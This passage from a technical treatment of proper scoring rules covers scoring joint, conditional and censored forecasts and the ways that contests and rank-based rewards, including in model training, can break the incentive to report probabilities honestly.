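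The score is proper for forecasts with finite variances and an invertible covariance matrix. It is strictly proper only within a class of forecasts where the means and covariances determine the whole distribution. Normal distributions form such a class, and so do joint forecasts of two yes-or-no quantities, since two means and a covariance determine the probabilities of all four outcomes. Outside such classes, a forecast with the right means and covariances but the wrong shape can get the same expected score as the true distribution. For example, a normal forecast can tie with a true distribution that has two peaks.

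Scores that use only pairs of quantities also miss dependence among three or more. Suppose three countries are negotiating, and the result will be either no treaty or a treaty between exactly two of them, with a probability of 1/4 for no treaty and for each possible pair. Each country then signs with probability 1/2, and each pair signs with probability 1/4, exactly as if the countries decided independently. A forecaster who treats the three decisions as independent gives a total probability of 1/2 to results that can't happen, which are one country signing alone and all three signing. This forecast still gets the same score as the true distribution under the Dawid-Sebastiani score, the variogram score and every separate score for one country. Under the joint log score, its loss is 2.08, compared with 1.39 for the true distribution.

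Changing units adds the same constant to every forecaster's Dawid-Sebastiani score, so the choice of units for each quantity doesn't affect how forecasters compare. But computing the score requires inverting the forecast's covariance matrix. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* notes that an ensemble must have more samples than quantities for this to work. Eight sampled answers are too few for ten quantities, unless the evaluator adds assumptions about the covariances.

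### Transforming and aggregating

*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for building such scores. The evaluator applies a chosen function T to both the forecast and the outcome, then uses a proper rule to score the transformed forecast against the transformed outcome. The evaluator can repeat this with other functions and add up the scores with fixed, nonnegative weights.

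The method preserves propriety because, if the outcome follows Q, the transformed outcome follows the transformed version of Q. An honest forecaster therefore reports the right distribution for the feature, and no other report has a better expected score. The resulting score is strictly proper if the underlying rule is strictly proper and T never gives two different outcomes the same value. Most useful features don't meet the second condition, because they are designed to discard some information about the outcome.

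A feature can be a total, a maximum or the number of events that happen. For the company that fails if a cut is both late and large, the relevant feature is whether both happen. The Brier score for that event has an expected value of 0.24 under the true forecast and 0.2625 under the independent one. Any other joint forecast that gives "late and large" a probability of 0.4 has the same expected score as the true forecast.

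The variogram score comes from the same method, with |xᵢ − xⱼ|^p as the function and squared error as the score. Pic and colleagues show that every kernel score is a sum of squared errors over some set of features. For the rate cut, the Brier score over the four cells is the sum of three one-event Brier scores, for "late", for "large" and for "the codes differ". The true forecast's score of 0.66 is the sum of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.16, in that order. None of the three scores is strictly proper for the joint forecast, but their sum is, because the three probabilities together determine the table.

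Feature scores are easier to interpret than a single overall score. Pic and colleagues simulated values on a grid of 400 points and built four flawed forecasts whose average CRPSs were nearly the same. One was biased, two had the wrong spread and one had the wrong shape. Of the four, the forecast with too much spread scored best on whether values exceeded 0.5, and the biased forecast scored best on whether they exceeded 1. An evaluator with only the CRPS would have had no reason to prefer one forecast over another for either threshold.

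A score can also judge a forecast by the decision it leads to. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) uses the cost of acting on a forecast as the score. Suppose failure would cost the company's owners 10 million, and insurance against it costs 3 million. If they act on the true probability of 0.4, they buy insurance and pay 3 million. If they act on the independent forecast's 0.25, they don't buy it, and their expected cost is 4 million. This score is proper because acting on the true distribution minimizes the expected cost. It is not strictly proper, because every forecast that leads to the same action gets the same score. Here, any forecast probability above 0.3 leads the owners to buy insurance, so it scores the same as the true 0.4.

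### Separating marginals from the copula

To score dependence by itself, an evaluator needs a description of it that leaves out the marginals. For continuous quantities, the evaluator can replace each value with its position in its own marginal distribution, so the median becomes 0.5 and the 90th percentile becomes 0.9. The joint distribution of these positions is called the copula. Abe Sklar proved that the marginals and the copula together determine the joint distribution, and that the copula is unique if the marginals are continuous. For yes-or-no quantities, many copulas are consistent with the same table of joint probabilities.

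The joint log score splits neatly along these lines:

−ln p(y) = −Σ ln pᵢ(yᵢ) − ln c(u₁, …, u_d).

Here pᵢ is the marginal density of quantity i, c is the density of the copula, and the u's are the outcome's positions in the forecaster's marginals. For the rate cut, the ratio p(t, s)/(p(t)p(s)) replaces c. The true forecast's dependence part averages −0.193, the negative of the mutual information.

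The dependence part is not a proper score on its own. A forecaster could give "late and large" a probability of 0.01, the mixed cells 0.001 each and "early and small" 0.988. The dependence part then averages −1.29, far better than the true probabilities would score, because under this forecast late cuts and large cuts are very rare but almost always occur together. The marginal part is bad enough to outweigh this gain, but only if the evaluator adds the two parts.

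In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Florian Ziel and Kevin Berk propose multiplying a score for the marginals by a score for the copula, such as the energy score of the values' positions within their marginals. They prefer a product to a sum because the marginal score usually has a unit and the copula score doesn't. They state that the product is strictly proper for continuous marginals if both scores are strictly proper, and proper otherwise. Pic and colleagues repeat the claim that multiplying positive scores preserves propriety.

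That is not true in general, because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. For the rate cut, multiply the Brier score for timing by the Brier score for size. Honest reports of 0.5 and 0.5 have an expected loss of 0.0625, but reporting 0.72 for late and 0.28 for large lowers it to 0.060. Ziel and Berk's product has the same problem, because the copula score weights the marginal score by an amount that depends on the outcome. With two independent quantities, the energy score of the positions is 0.12 if both outcomes land at their medians and 0.50 if both land at an extreme. Extreme outcomes therefore get more weight, and forecasters can lower their expected loss by exaggerating the tails. Adding the scores instead, with a fixed scale for the marginal part, avoids this.

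Both versions also need the outcome's position in the true marginals, which are unknown. If the evaluator uses the forecaster's marginals instead, the transformation depends on the forecast, so Pic and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies. Ziel and Berk warn that a forecaster with the wrong marginals can then get a better copula score than the true distribution. In the example with two independent quantities, an honest forecast has an average copula loss of 0.26. A forecaster who states enormous uncertainty around the right medians puts every outcome near position 0.5, which lowers the loss to about 0.12.

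Ziel and Berk address this by collecting the positions from many forecasts and replacing them with their ranks, so that they spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method suits daily forecasts of the same quantities, but it can't work for a single question, and it makes each forecast's score depend on the others in the collection.

### Adding a strictly proper score

A positive amount of a strictly proper score makes any sum of proper scores strictly proper. Let S₁ be strictly proper and S₂ proper, with fixed weights a > 0 and b ≥ 0, and suppose the true forecast has finite expected scores. For any report P that differs from the true distribution Q,

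aS₁(P, Q) + bS₂(P, Q) > aS₁(Q, Q) + bS₂(Q, Q).

The first term on the left is strictly larger than the first term on the right, and the second term on the left is at least as large as the second on the right. The true distribution is therefore the only report that minimizes the expected loss.

If a strictly proper score already has the right minimum, it may seem pointless to add anything. But a model with limited data and capacity never reaches the minimum exactly, and the sum changes which errors cost the most on the way there. These are the expected losses for three rate-cut forecasts:

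| Score | True forecast | Independent forecast | Late, large cut ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy score | 0.400 | 0.427 | 0.627 |
| Variogram score | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Sum | 0.560 | 0.677 | 0.787 |

Adding the variogram score raises the penalty for ignoring the dependence from 0.026 to 0.116. The energy score still penalizes the forecast that rules out a late, large cut.

Raeth and Ludwig tested such a sum by training generative models on a mix of the energy score and the decision cost. In a synthetic task, outcomes clustered around two values, and the costly cluster had a true overall probability of 0.4. Models trained on the energy score alone gave that cluster too little probability, and adding the decision cost moved the probability toward 0.4. When they removed the energy score, the models still led to good actions, but their samples drifted to extreme values unrelated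 to the real outcomes.

Their wind power task showed a more practical benefit. An operator commits to a power output six hours ahead, but turbines shut down in very strong winds, so missing a storm is expensive. With 90% of the weight on the decision cost, one type of model improved by 12% on the energy score and 11% on cost in strong winds, but got slightly worse in the range where turbines produce steady maximum power. A second type of model gained less consistently. In a frost protection task, putting more weight on the decision cost worsened the energy score and hardly changed the average cost. Raeth and Ludwig conclude that the weight needs tuning for each task and that each decision maker needs a separate model.

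Lang and colleagues add a strictly proper score for a different reason. They train weather models on energy scores for small neighborhoods of the map, and these scores can miss dependence between distant places. Suppose one neighborhood contains places A and B, another contains B and C, and B is independent of both A and C. Then A and C could be identical or unrelated without changing either neighborhood's score. Adding the energy score of the whole map with a weight of 0.1 makes the combined score strictly proper.

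Evaluation has less need for a single combined score. *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (2026), for example, reports energy, log and variogram scores side by side, and Scheuerer and Hamill recommend always considering several scores. Separate scores help show what went wrong, although they may rank imperfect forecasts differently.

### Choosing features and weights

Whoever designs the evaluation decides which errors are penalized most heavily. *Prediction of spatio-temporal data on meshed surfaces using advection-diffusion SPDEs* (2026) says that the variogram score's weights rest on "subjective expert decisions". In weather forecasting, distance can guide the choice of weights. Nearby places usually depend on each other more, so Scheuerer and Hamill suggest giving closer pairs more weight. *STIPP* (2026), a study of forecasts for the French Alps, computes the spatial variogram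 score only over groups of five nearby stations, because weakly correlated pairs add mostly noise.

Ten questions about politics and economics form 45 pairs, with no geographic distances to use for setting each pair's weight. Equal weights are a common software default, but they let many barely related pairs outweigh a few important ones. Weights based on past correlations would miss new links, such as when a trade dispute suddenly ties an election to an exchange rate.

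Adding up marginal scores raises a similar problem, because quantities with more uncertainty tend to have larger CRPSs and so dominate the sum. Bolin (2025) describes a scaled CRPS that corrects for this:

SCRPS(P, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The logarithm in this score penalizes overstated uncertainty, which dividing the CRPS by the forecast's own spread would reward on its own. If a quantity is normally distributed, doubling the forecast's standard deviation from its true value raises the expected loss by 0.14.

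The weights a loss gives to different scales and variables can matter as much as, or more than, the method used to make it sensitive to spatial patterns. Lang and colleagues found this when they trained weather models with twelve different losses and compared how realistically the forecasts varied over short and long distances.

When an evaluator uses only feature scores, a forecaster can neglect everything else without penalty. In training, no reward constrains the neglected parts of the forecast, so they can drift, as the samples did toward extreme values in Raeth and Ludwig's experiment. One remedy is to draw the feature at random after the forecaster has submitted a full joint forecast. For instance, the evaluator could pick a random direction and use the CRPS to score the weighted sum of the quantities that it defines. The average score over these draws is proportional to the energy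 score, so the method is strictly proper as long as the draw doesn't depend on the outcome. However, each individual score is noisier, and the penalty for missing dependence is as diluted as before.

The rules for whole joint distributions and for chosen features compare as follows:

| Rule | Strictly proper? | What the forecast must supply | Units | Known blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
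| Joint log score | Yes, for tables and densities | Probability or density of the outcome | New units add a constant | No credit for near misses |
| Brier score over cells | Yes, for tables | Probability of every cell | None | All wrong cells count alike |
| Quadratic score | Yes, if the squared density has a finite integral | Density and the integral of its square | Those of the density | No credit for near misses |
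| Energy score, 0 < β < 2 | Yes, if E‖X‖^β is finite | Samples | Outcome's unit to the power β; mixed units need rescaling | Dependence has a small effect |
| Gaussian kernel score | Yes | Samples | None, but λ sets a scale | Errors much smaller or larger than that scale |
| Multivariate CRPS | Yes, with finite total weight and positive weight everywhere | Joint cumulative probabilities or samples | Depend on the weights | Thresholds with little weight |
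| Variogram score of order p | No; proper if 2p-th moments are finite | Samples | Common unit to the power 2p | Shared shifts, order of events, links among three or more |
| Dawid-Sebastiani score | Only where means and covariances fix the distribution; otherwise proper if variances are finite | Means and an invertible covariance matrix | New units add a constant | Shape beyond means and covariances |
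| Marginal plus copula score | Yes, for continuous quantities with known true marginals, if both parts are | Marginals and copula, or samples | Marginal part needs a fixed scale | Estimated marginals can reward wrong spreads |
| Marginal times copula score | Not proper in general | Marginals and copula, or samples | Those of the marginal score | Can reward exaggerated tails |
| Score of a transformed outcome | Only if the score is and T keeps all outcomes distinct; otherwise proper | Distribution of the feature, or samples | Those of the feature's score | Whatever the feature leaves out |
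| Decision cost | No; proper | Enough to choose the best action | Those of the cost | Errors that don't change the action |
| Weighted sum of proper scores | Yes, if a part with positive weight is | Whatever each part needs | Weights must reconcile the units | Errors that only low-weight parts detect |

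## Scoring when, how much and on what condition

In the rate-cut tables, the bank was certain to cut. In most real questions, the event may not happen, and then it has no date or size. A forecast of such an event needs a probability that it happens, a distribution for its date if it does, and a distribution for its size given the date. The log score combines these different parts without the need to choose weights.

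### The chain rule of the log score

The probability of a cut on date d with size s is a product:

p(cut, d, s) = P(cut) · p(d | cut) · p(s | d, cut).

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−ln p(cut, d, s) = −ln P(cut) − ln p(d | cut) − ln p(s | d, cut).

The joint loss is the sum of the losses for occurrence, for date given occurrence, and for size given date. If the bank doesn't cut, there is no date or size to score, so the loss is −ln(1 − P(cut)).

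Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.6 probability of a cut and, if there is a cut, a 0.5 probability that it is large. The loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if there is no cut, and −ln 0.6 − ln 0.5 = 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20 if there is a cut of either size. Now suppose the forecast also includes the date, with the same dependence as before: a cut is as likely to be early as late, and it is large with probability 0.8 if late and 0.2 if early.

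| Resolution | Probability | Occurrence | Date | Size | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cut | 0.40 | 0.92 | – | – | 0.92 |
| Early, small | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1.43 |
| Early, large | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.81 |
| Late, small | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.81 |
| Late, large | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1.43 |

A forecaster who ignores the link between date and size has a size loss of 0.69 after every cut. This adds an average of 0.193 to the loss per cut, as before, but only 0.116 per question, because 40% of questions end without a cut.

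If the date is continuous, its part of the loss uses a density, so changing its units shifts the loss, but only when a cut happens. As before, the shift doesn't change how forecasters compare.

An evaluator can also use other scores for the parts. The sum of the scores is strictly proper if every part is, because a forecaster can't improve the expected score on one part by misreporting another. Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts* for events that can happen any number of times. The evaluator scores the forecast for the number of events, then the forecast for their dates and sizes given that number. If nothing happens, only the forecast for the number is scored. For the rate cut, the evaluator could use a Brier score for occurrence and a CRPS each for date and size, with fixed weights to reconcile the units.

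If all the parts are log scores, the sum is again the joint log score. For example, suppose a forecaster expects cuts to arrive independently at a constant rate of 0.1 per month (a Poisson process), or 1.2 per year on average. The loss for a year is 1.2 if no cut comes, and each cut adds −ln 0.1 = 2.30, so a year with two cuts has a loss of 5.81.

Averaging over the parts that resolve is a mistake because it rewards misreporting the probability of a cut. A cut gives three scores and no cut gives one, so the occurrence score gets full weight when there is no cut but only a third when there is. If occurrence is scored with the Brier score and the true probability of a cut is 0.6, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0.33. Brehmer and colleagues likewise warn against dividing the total by the number of events.

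Scoring only the size of actual cuts also fails, because a forecaster can then give a cut any probability without affecting its score. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) shows that adding a strictly proper score for whether the event occurs fixes this. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) uses the same split for extreme values, scoring forecasts of whether a quantity passes a threshold and, if it does, by how much.

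### Dates that are still unknown

Evaluators often have to score a forecast of an event's date before the event has happened. Statisticians call such a date right-censored, meaning that they know only that it falls after some time c. Medical studies that end while some patients are still alive have the same problem, so most of the theory comes from survival analysis.

Dropping the open questions would bias the results. If an evaluator waits twelve months and scores only the questions where a cut came, a forecaster scores best by saying that a cut within twelve months is certain. Training data can have the same flaw. Among questions about whether something will happen by 2030, nearly all that resolve by 2026 will resolve "yes".

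Metaculus faces a related problem because it averages each forecaster's score over the life of a question. Its FAQ gives the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, if they keep their job, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. If the average covered only the time before the question resolved, an honest first-week forecast of 24% would earn 36 points on average and a forecast of 99% would earn 68. Metaculus therefore assigns zero points to the time between an early resolution and the planned close. With this rule, the honest forecast earns 56 points on average and the 99% forecast earns 48.

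The censored log score can be computed whether or not the event has happened yet. If the event happened at time t, the loss is −ln f(t), where f is the forecast density. If it hasn't happened by time c, the loss is −ln(1 − F(c)), where F(c) is the forecast probability of an event by then. Suppose the forecaster gave a 0.3 chance of a cut within six months and a 0.6 chance within twelve. If no cut has come, the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 after six months and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 after twelve.

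Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that this score is proper if the end of follow-up is independent of the event's date, given the forecaster's information. A close date fixed in advance meets this condition. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) give a general method in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* that also covers other scores. The method combines the forecast's probabilities for all dates after the close date into a single probability of "not yet", which is also how the outcome is recorded if the event hasn't happened by then, and then applies an ordinary proper score.

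These are the main scores for a question that closes at a fixed time c:

| Score | Loss if the event happens at t ≤ c | Loss if it hasn't happened by c | Proper? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Censored log score | −ln f(t) | −ln(1 − F(c)) | Yes |
| Survival-CRPS | ∫₀ᵗ F² + ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − F)² | ∫₀ᶜ F² | No |
| CRPS stopped at the close | ∫₀ᵗ F² + ∫ₜᶜ (1 − F)² | ∫₀ᶜ F² | Yes |
| Brier score for "by time h", with h ≤ c | (1 − F(h))² if t ≤ h, otherwise F(h)² | F(h)² | Yes |

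*Countdown Regression* (2018) introduced the Survival-CRPS and described it as proper, but Rindt and colleagues showed that it isn't. If the event happens by the close date, the score penalizes any probability the forecast put on later dates, and if it doesn't, the score gives no reward for having put that probability after the close date rather than on it. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by moving all the later probability to the close date.

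Suppose a cut comes within twelve months with probability 0.6 and otherwise at month 24. Moving the remaining 0.4 of probability from month 24 to month 12 lowers the expected loss by 0.6 × 12 × 0.4² = 1.15 months. A forecaster who honestly gave "never" a probability of 0.4 would have an infinite loss whenever a cut came. In an example by Rindt and colleagues, a false distribution had a better Survival-CRPS (1.65) than the true one (3.88), while the censored log score ranked them correctly. Jonkers and colleagues fix the problem by stopping the integral at the close date.

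No score can test the part of a forecast that covers dates after the close. Jonkers and colleagues point out that with two years of follow-up, a five-year probability has to rest on extrapolation.

### When follow-up ends at random

Follow-up doesn't always end on a planned date. Suppose an evaluator wants a Brier score for "a cut within twelve months", but a random half of the questions lose their data source after six months. The record then includes every cut from the first six months, but only half of the later cuts and half of the cases with no cut. If the true probabilities of these three outcomes are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, cuts make up (0.3 + 0.15)/(0.3 + 0.15 + 0.2) = 69% of the known results. A forecaster scored only on those results does best by reporting 0.69 instead of the true 0.6.

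The usual remedy is inverse probability of censoring weighting, which gives each known result more weight the less likely it was to remain observable. Here the results from after month six count double, and the best report is 0.6 again. The CRPS needs similar weights, but the censored log score doesn't, because a question that loses its source at month six still contributes −ln(1 − F(6)).

Rindt and colleagues show that applying the same weights to all questions is proper only if follow-up is equally likely to end for every kind of question. If statistical agencies shut down more often in unstable economies, for example, the weights have to reflect that. In their counterexample, a false forecast scored better than the true one, with a weighted Brier score of 0.204 compared with 0.220 (lower is better).

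The weights also must not come from the forecast being scored. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) extended the log, Brier, ranked probability and pinball scores to censored dates, using weights that depend on the distribution of event dates. These scores are proper if the weights use the true distribution, which is unknown. When Jonkers and colleagues calculated the weights from each candidate forecast instead, the Brier and ranked probability versions ranked the true distribution last of five in a test against forecasts designed to exploit them. When the weights were based on when follow-up ends, and so were the same for every forecaster, the true distribution ranked first in all four of their test settings.

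*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that both the weighted Brier score and the censored log score can become improper when some events never happen and follow-up is finite. But its proof leaves cases that never resolve out of the expected loss, which amounts to dropping the open questions. The result doesn't apply if the evaluator scores every open question as "not yet" at a fixed close date.

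The log score did better in their simulations. With test sets of 10 to 10,000 cases, wrong forecasts never scored significantly better on average than the true one under the censored log score. Under the weighted Brier score for a late horizon, wrong forecasts did so in 12% of simulations with 10 cases and 1.3% with 500. The log score's values depended on how finely the forecasts divided time, although the ranking of models mostly stayed the same. Forecasters who give a probability for each month should therefore all use the same months.

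All these guarantees fail if follow-up ends for reasons related to the event. For example, if a platform cancels questions about a country when a crisis there makes the facts hard to establish, the remaining questions understate the effect of crises, and none of these scores corrects that.

The same method works for several dates at once. Suppose a model's sample has one company launching a product in month 5 and a rival in month 20, and the question closes at month 12. The evaluator replaces the 20 with 12, so the sample becomes (5, 12). If the first company launches in month 4 and the rival hasn't launched by the close, the outcome is (4, 12), and the distance between the sample and the outcome is 1 month. The energy score of the changed samples is proper for everything up to the close.

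Jonkers and colleagues used this score to train a neural network that generates samples of linked dates. On simulated data with ten dates, the network's censored energy score was 1.338, close to the true distribution's 1.313 and better than the 1.640 of a network that treated the end of follow-up as the date of the event. On the full dates, including those after follow-up ended, the network's energy score was 14.3 and the true distribution's was 9.5, because the training data contained too little information about late dates for the network to learn them.

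### Events with no date or size

The log score and the Brier score over cells treat "no cut" as one more cell. Earthquake forecasters often use cells too. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) describes grids whose cells each span 0.1 by 0.1 degrees, 0.1 units of magnitude and five years. A cell without an earthquake is recorded as a "no", so it needs no date or magnitude.

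Distance-based scores such as the CRPS and energy score need a position for every outcome. If the bank never cuts, the evaluator has to invent a date and a size, and the score depends on the choice. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.3 for a cut in month 3, 0.3 for a cut in month 9 and 0.4 for no cut. One forecaster gets the total chance of a cut right but puts all of it on month 3. Another divides the dates evenly but gives a cut a probability of 0.8. These are their expected CRPS penalties, in months, for two placeholder dates:

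| Forecast | "No cut" coded as month 12 | "No cut" coded as month 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong dates | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Wrong chance of a cut | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The score is strictly proper with either placeholder, since both distinguish "no cut" from every possible cut. But switching placeholders reverses the ranking of the two forecasters. For dates, the question's closing date is a sensible placeholder, because it gives the same result as stopping the CRPS at that date.

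Sizes have no such natural limit. Zero works as a placeholder for the size of a rate change that doesn't happen, but not for the price in a takeover that collapses or the vote share of a candidate who never runs. If the placeholder is also a possible size and no other coordinate records whether the event happened, a forecast gets the same score whether the event happened with that size or didn't happen at all, so the score is no longer strictly proper.

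A kernel score can put "no cut" at the same distance D from every cut, so that it needs no place on the size scale. D must be more than a quarter of the distance L between the smallest and largest possible cuts. Suppose a forecaster is sure of a cut but thinks the smallest and largest sizes are equally likely. An honest report has an expected loss of L/2 − L/4 = L/4, while a confident forecast of "no cut" has a loss of D. If D were below L/4, the false forecast would have the lower expected loss. Above that limit, the evaluator still has to choose D, which determines how much errors about whether a cut happens count relative to errors about its size.

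Brehmer and colleagues split the score into two parts, so the evaluator doesn't need to define a distance between "no cut" and a cut. The evaluator scores the share of samples that contain a cut and, if one happens, uses only those samples to score its date and size. This works poorly for rare events and small ensembles because often no sample contains the event, which leaves no date or size to score when it happens. A fixed penalty for such cases would give the model an incentive to sample the event more often than its own probability estimate implies.

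### Conditional questions that can be void

A conditional question asks for a probability assuming something else happens, and the evaluator cancels the question if that condition fails. The size part of the chain is one example, since the evaluator cancels it if the bank doesn't cut. Another is whether the bank will make a large cut if unemployment passes 6%.

*Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) shows that scoring the conditional distribution for the condition that occurred gives a proper score. If the condition has probability r and the true conditional probability is q, reporting p instead of q adds r(p − q)² to the expected Brier penalty. As long as r is above zero, the expected penalty is smallest only when p = q. This assumes that the forecast doesn't affect whether the condition occurs, which is false when people use the forecast to decide whether to bring it about.

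Forecasts conditional on rare events are hard to evaluate because they can seldom be scored. If unemployment has a 5% chance of passing 6%, questions conditional on that resolve once in twenty on average, and a batch of twenty has a 36% chance of producing no result. Suppose the true conditional probability is 0.7, which an honest forecaster reports, while a rival says 0.5. The honest forecaster's average advantage is 0.04 per resolved question, with a standard deviation of 0.18. For the expected advantage to reach two standard errors, the evaluator needs about 84 resolved questions, or about 1,680 questions in total.

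Void questions are also a problem in training. All the rollouts in a GRPO group get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the compute spent on them. Multiplying the score by 20 when the condition occurs would restore the question's average weight, but it wouldn't produce more results.

The alternative is to ask for the full joint table of condition and outcome, which can be scored whether or not the condition occurs. By the chain rule, its log score is the score for the condition plus the score for the outcome given whichever condition occurred. The evaluator gets more information about the chance of high unemployment and about cuts without it, but none about cuts under high unemployment. Reporting 0.5 instead of 0.7 in that branch worsens the average score by 0.05 × 0.082 = 0.004, whether the evaluator scores the conditional question alone or the whole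 table.

The Brier score over the table's four cells gives errors in a rare branch even less weight. Such an error changes the cell probabilities by r(p − q), and the score squares this, so the penalty is 2r²(p − q)². In the example, the penalty is 0.0002, a tenth of the 0.002 from the void question. An evaluator who cares about rare branches should therefore use the log score for the table or score the branches separately.

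According to *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), adding strictly proper scores for marginal and conditional forecasts gives a strictly proper score for the joint distribution if those forecasts together determine it. The chance of high unemployment and the chances of a large cut with and without high unemployment determine the joint distribution here. If one branch were not scored, the forecaster could report any probability for it without affecting the score.

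People often ask conditional questions to learn how much a condition would change the outcome. Only one branch resolves, so nobody can observe this difference in a single case. Scoring both branches rewards an honest report of each probability, but the gap between the two probabilities may reflect a common cause. For instance, a recession could bring both high unemployment and a large interest rate cut.

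### Forecasts submitted as functions

A forecaster can cover many conditions at once by submitting a function, a program that takes inputs and returns probabilities. QURI, a research group that develops forecasting tools, calls these "scorable functions". In one of its examples, the function takes the US central bank's interest rate and the unemployment rate and returns a distribution for inflation in any month from January 2024 to December 2026. Another would give the joint distribution of the president's party and the party balance in Congress and the Supreme Court for every year to 2100.

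To score a function, the evaluator waits for the real inputs, runs the function on them and applies a proper score to the distribution it returns. Each possible input is therefore like the condition of a question that is void unless the condition is met. The inflation function gets 36 results, one per month, but if unemployment stays between 4% and 5% throughout, its forecasts of inflation at 8% unemployment are never tested. Neighboring months also tend to have similar inflation, so the 36 results provide less evidence than results from 36 unrelated questions would.

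A forecast written as a function of time can automatically lower its probability of an event as the deadline approaches. The evaluator then has to fix each day's weight in advance, for the same reason that Metaculus keeps counting the remaining days after a question resolves early.

A submitted program can also be a simulator that produces a random scenario each time it runs, such as a list of cuts with dates and sizes. A language model could write the simulator in a single rollout, and that simulator would be a complete forecast. Running a short program 10,000 times usually takes far less compute than asking a language model for 10,000 scenarios, so it is practical to draw enough scenarios that sampling error hardly matters.

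However, a simulator doesn't usually provide the density that the joint log score needs. Brehmer and colleagues note that explicit densities exist for only some models of random events. In *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021), Heinrich-Mertsching, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues instead score summary statistics estimated from repeated simulations, such as how strongly events cluster. They applied the method to earthquakes in northern California and to the positions of fir trees in a forest reserve. It works for any model that can simulate events, but like other feature scores, it tests only the chosen statistics.

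QURI says that platforms would need to standardize the inputs and outputs and pay to run the functions. Existing services accept narrower kinds of programs. The competition site Kaggle runs submitted models on hidden test data, and the hedge fund Numerai scores its contributors' models on live market data. QURI's proposal would extend this approach to general questions about the future, but it includes no trial results.

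## When a proper score stops rewarding an honest forecast

A proper score makes honesty the best policy only under conditions that the definition takes for granted. John McCarthy stated one of them in 1956: neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out that most later work has kept this assumption. The full list is longer:

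- The forecaster wants the best expected score, not the best rank.
- The outcome doesn't determine which forecasts count.
- The forecaster can't improve its score by skipping questions.
- The forecast doesn't change the probability of the event.
- The forecast doesn't determine which conditional question resolves.
- The reward contains no other term that favors a dishonest report.

### Rewarding rank instead of score

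Suppose two forecasters both believe that a rate cut has a probability of 0.6, and the one with the lower loss wins a prize. If one honestly reports 0.6, the other can report anything higher and win whenever the cut comes, which happens with probability 0.6. Reporting 0.6 as well would produce a tie, with a 0.5 chance of winning if a coin toss decides. A report of 1 wins as often as a report of 0.61, because the prize doesn't depend on how far apart the losses are.

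The incentive to misreport can be much stronger when forecasters' beliefs differ. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and the rival reports 90%. By the first forecaster's own belief, an honest report has only a 20% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event doesn't happen. Any report above 90% wins if the event does happen, which raises the chance to 80%.

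Andrew Landgraf exploited this to win a 2017 Kaggle contest on college basketball. He modeled both the games and the other contestants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly optimal only if it has a random element. Without one, a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can make infinitely many different reports, so some different reports must always lead to the same result. They propose a lottery in which a better proper score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize. With two forecasters and the Brier score, a forecaster's chance is one half, plus half the amount by which the rival's loss exceeds its own. In the rate-cut example, an honest report of 0.6 then wins with probability 0.50, and a report of 1 wins with probability 0.42.

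The lottery's drawback is that greater accuracy raises the chance of winning only slightly. The forecaster who believes 0.8 and faces a rival at 0.9 has a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that forecasters have little reason to work hard if a much better forecast gets few extra tickets. It adds that the reputation from a high rank can outweigh the prize, and that forecasters can choose which of their results to publicize.

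Witkowski and colleagues also propose holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. But this version guarantees honesty only if learning about one event wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the others, so it doesn't suit linked questions. For those, a single lottery based on the scores for all the events is suitable.

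Metaculus divides its tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score and pays nothing for negative totals. Squaring rewards variance as well as skill. If a forecaster averages m points per question with standard deviation s, the expected square of the total over n independent questions is n²m² + ns². With many questions, the skill term, n²m², dominates, which fits Metaculus' judgment that the method is effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters. For someone with m near zero, the variance term, ns², dominates, and exaggerating forecasts can raise the expected prize. Having many questions helps less when they are linked, because their scores rise and fall together. Metaculus reduces the weight of highly correlated questions.

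The same flaw appears in training if the reward depends only on which of two rollouts scored better. When the true probability is 0.6, a rollout that reports 0.9 beats one that reports 0.6 60% of the time, so training pushes the forecasts toward 1. Subtracting the other forecasters' average score is harmless, because a forecaster can't change that average by misreporting. Dividing by the sum of all scores distorts the reward because the sum varies with the outcome, and the rescaling in some versions of GRPO can also distort it.

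### Scoring only the extreme outcomes

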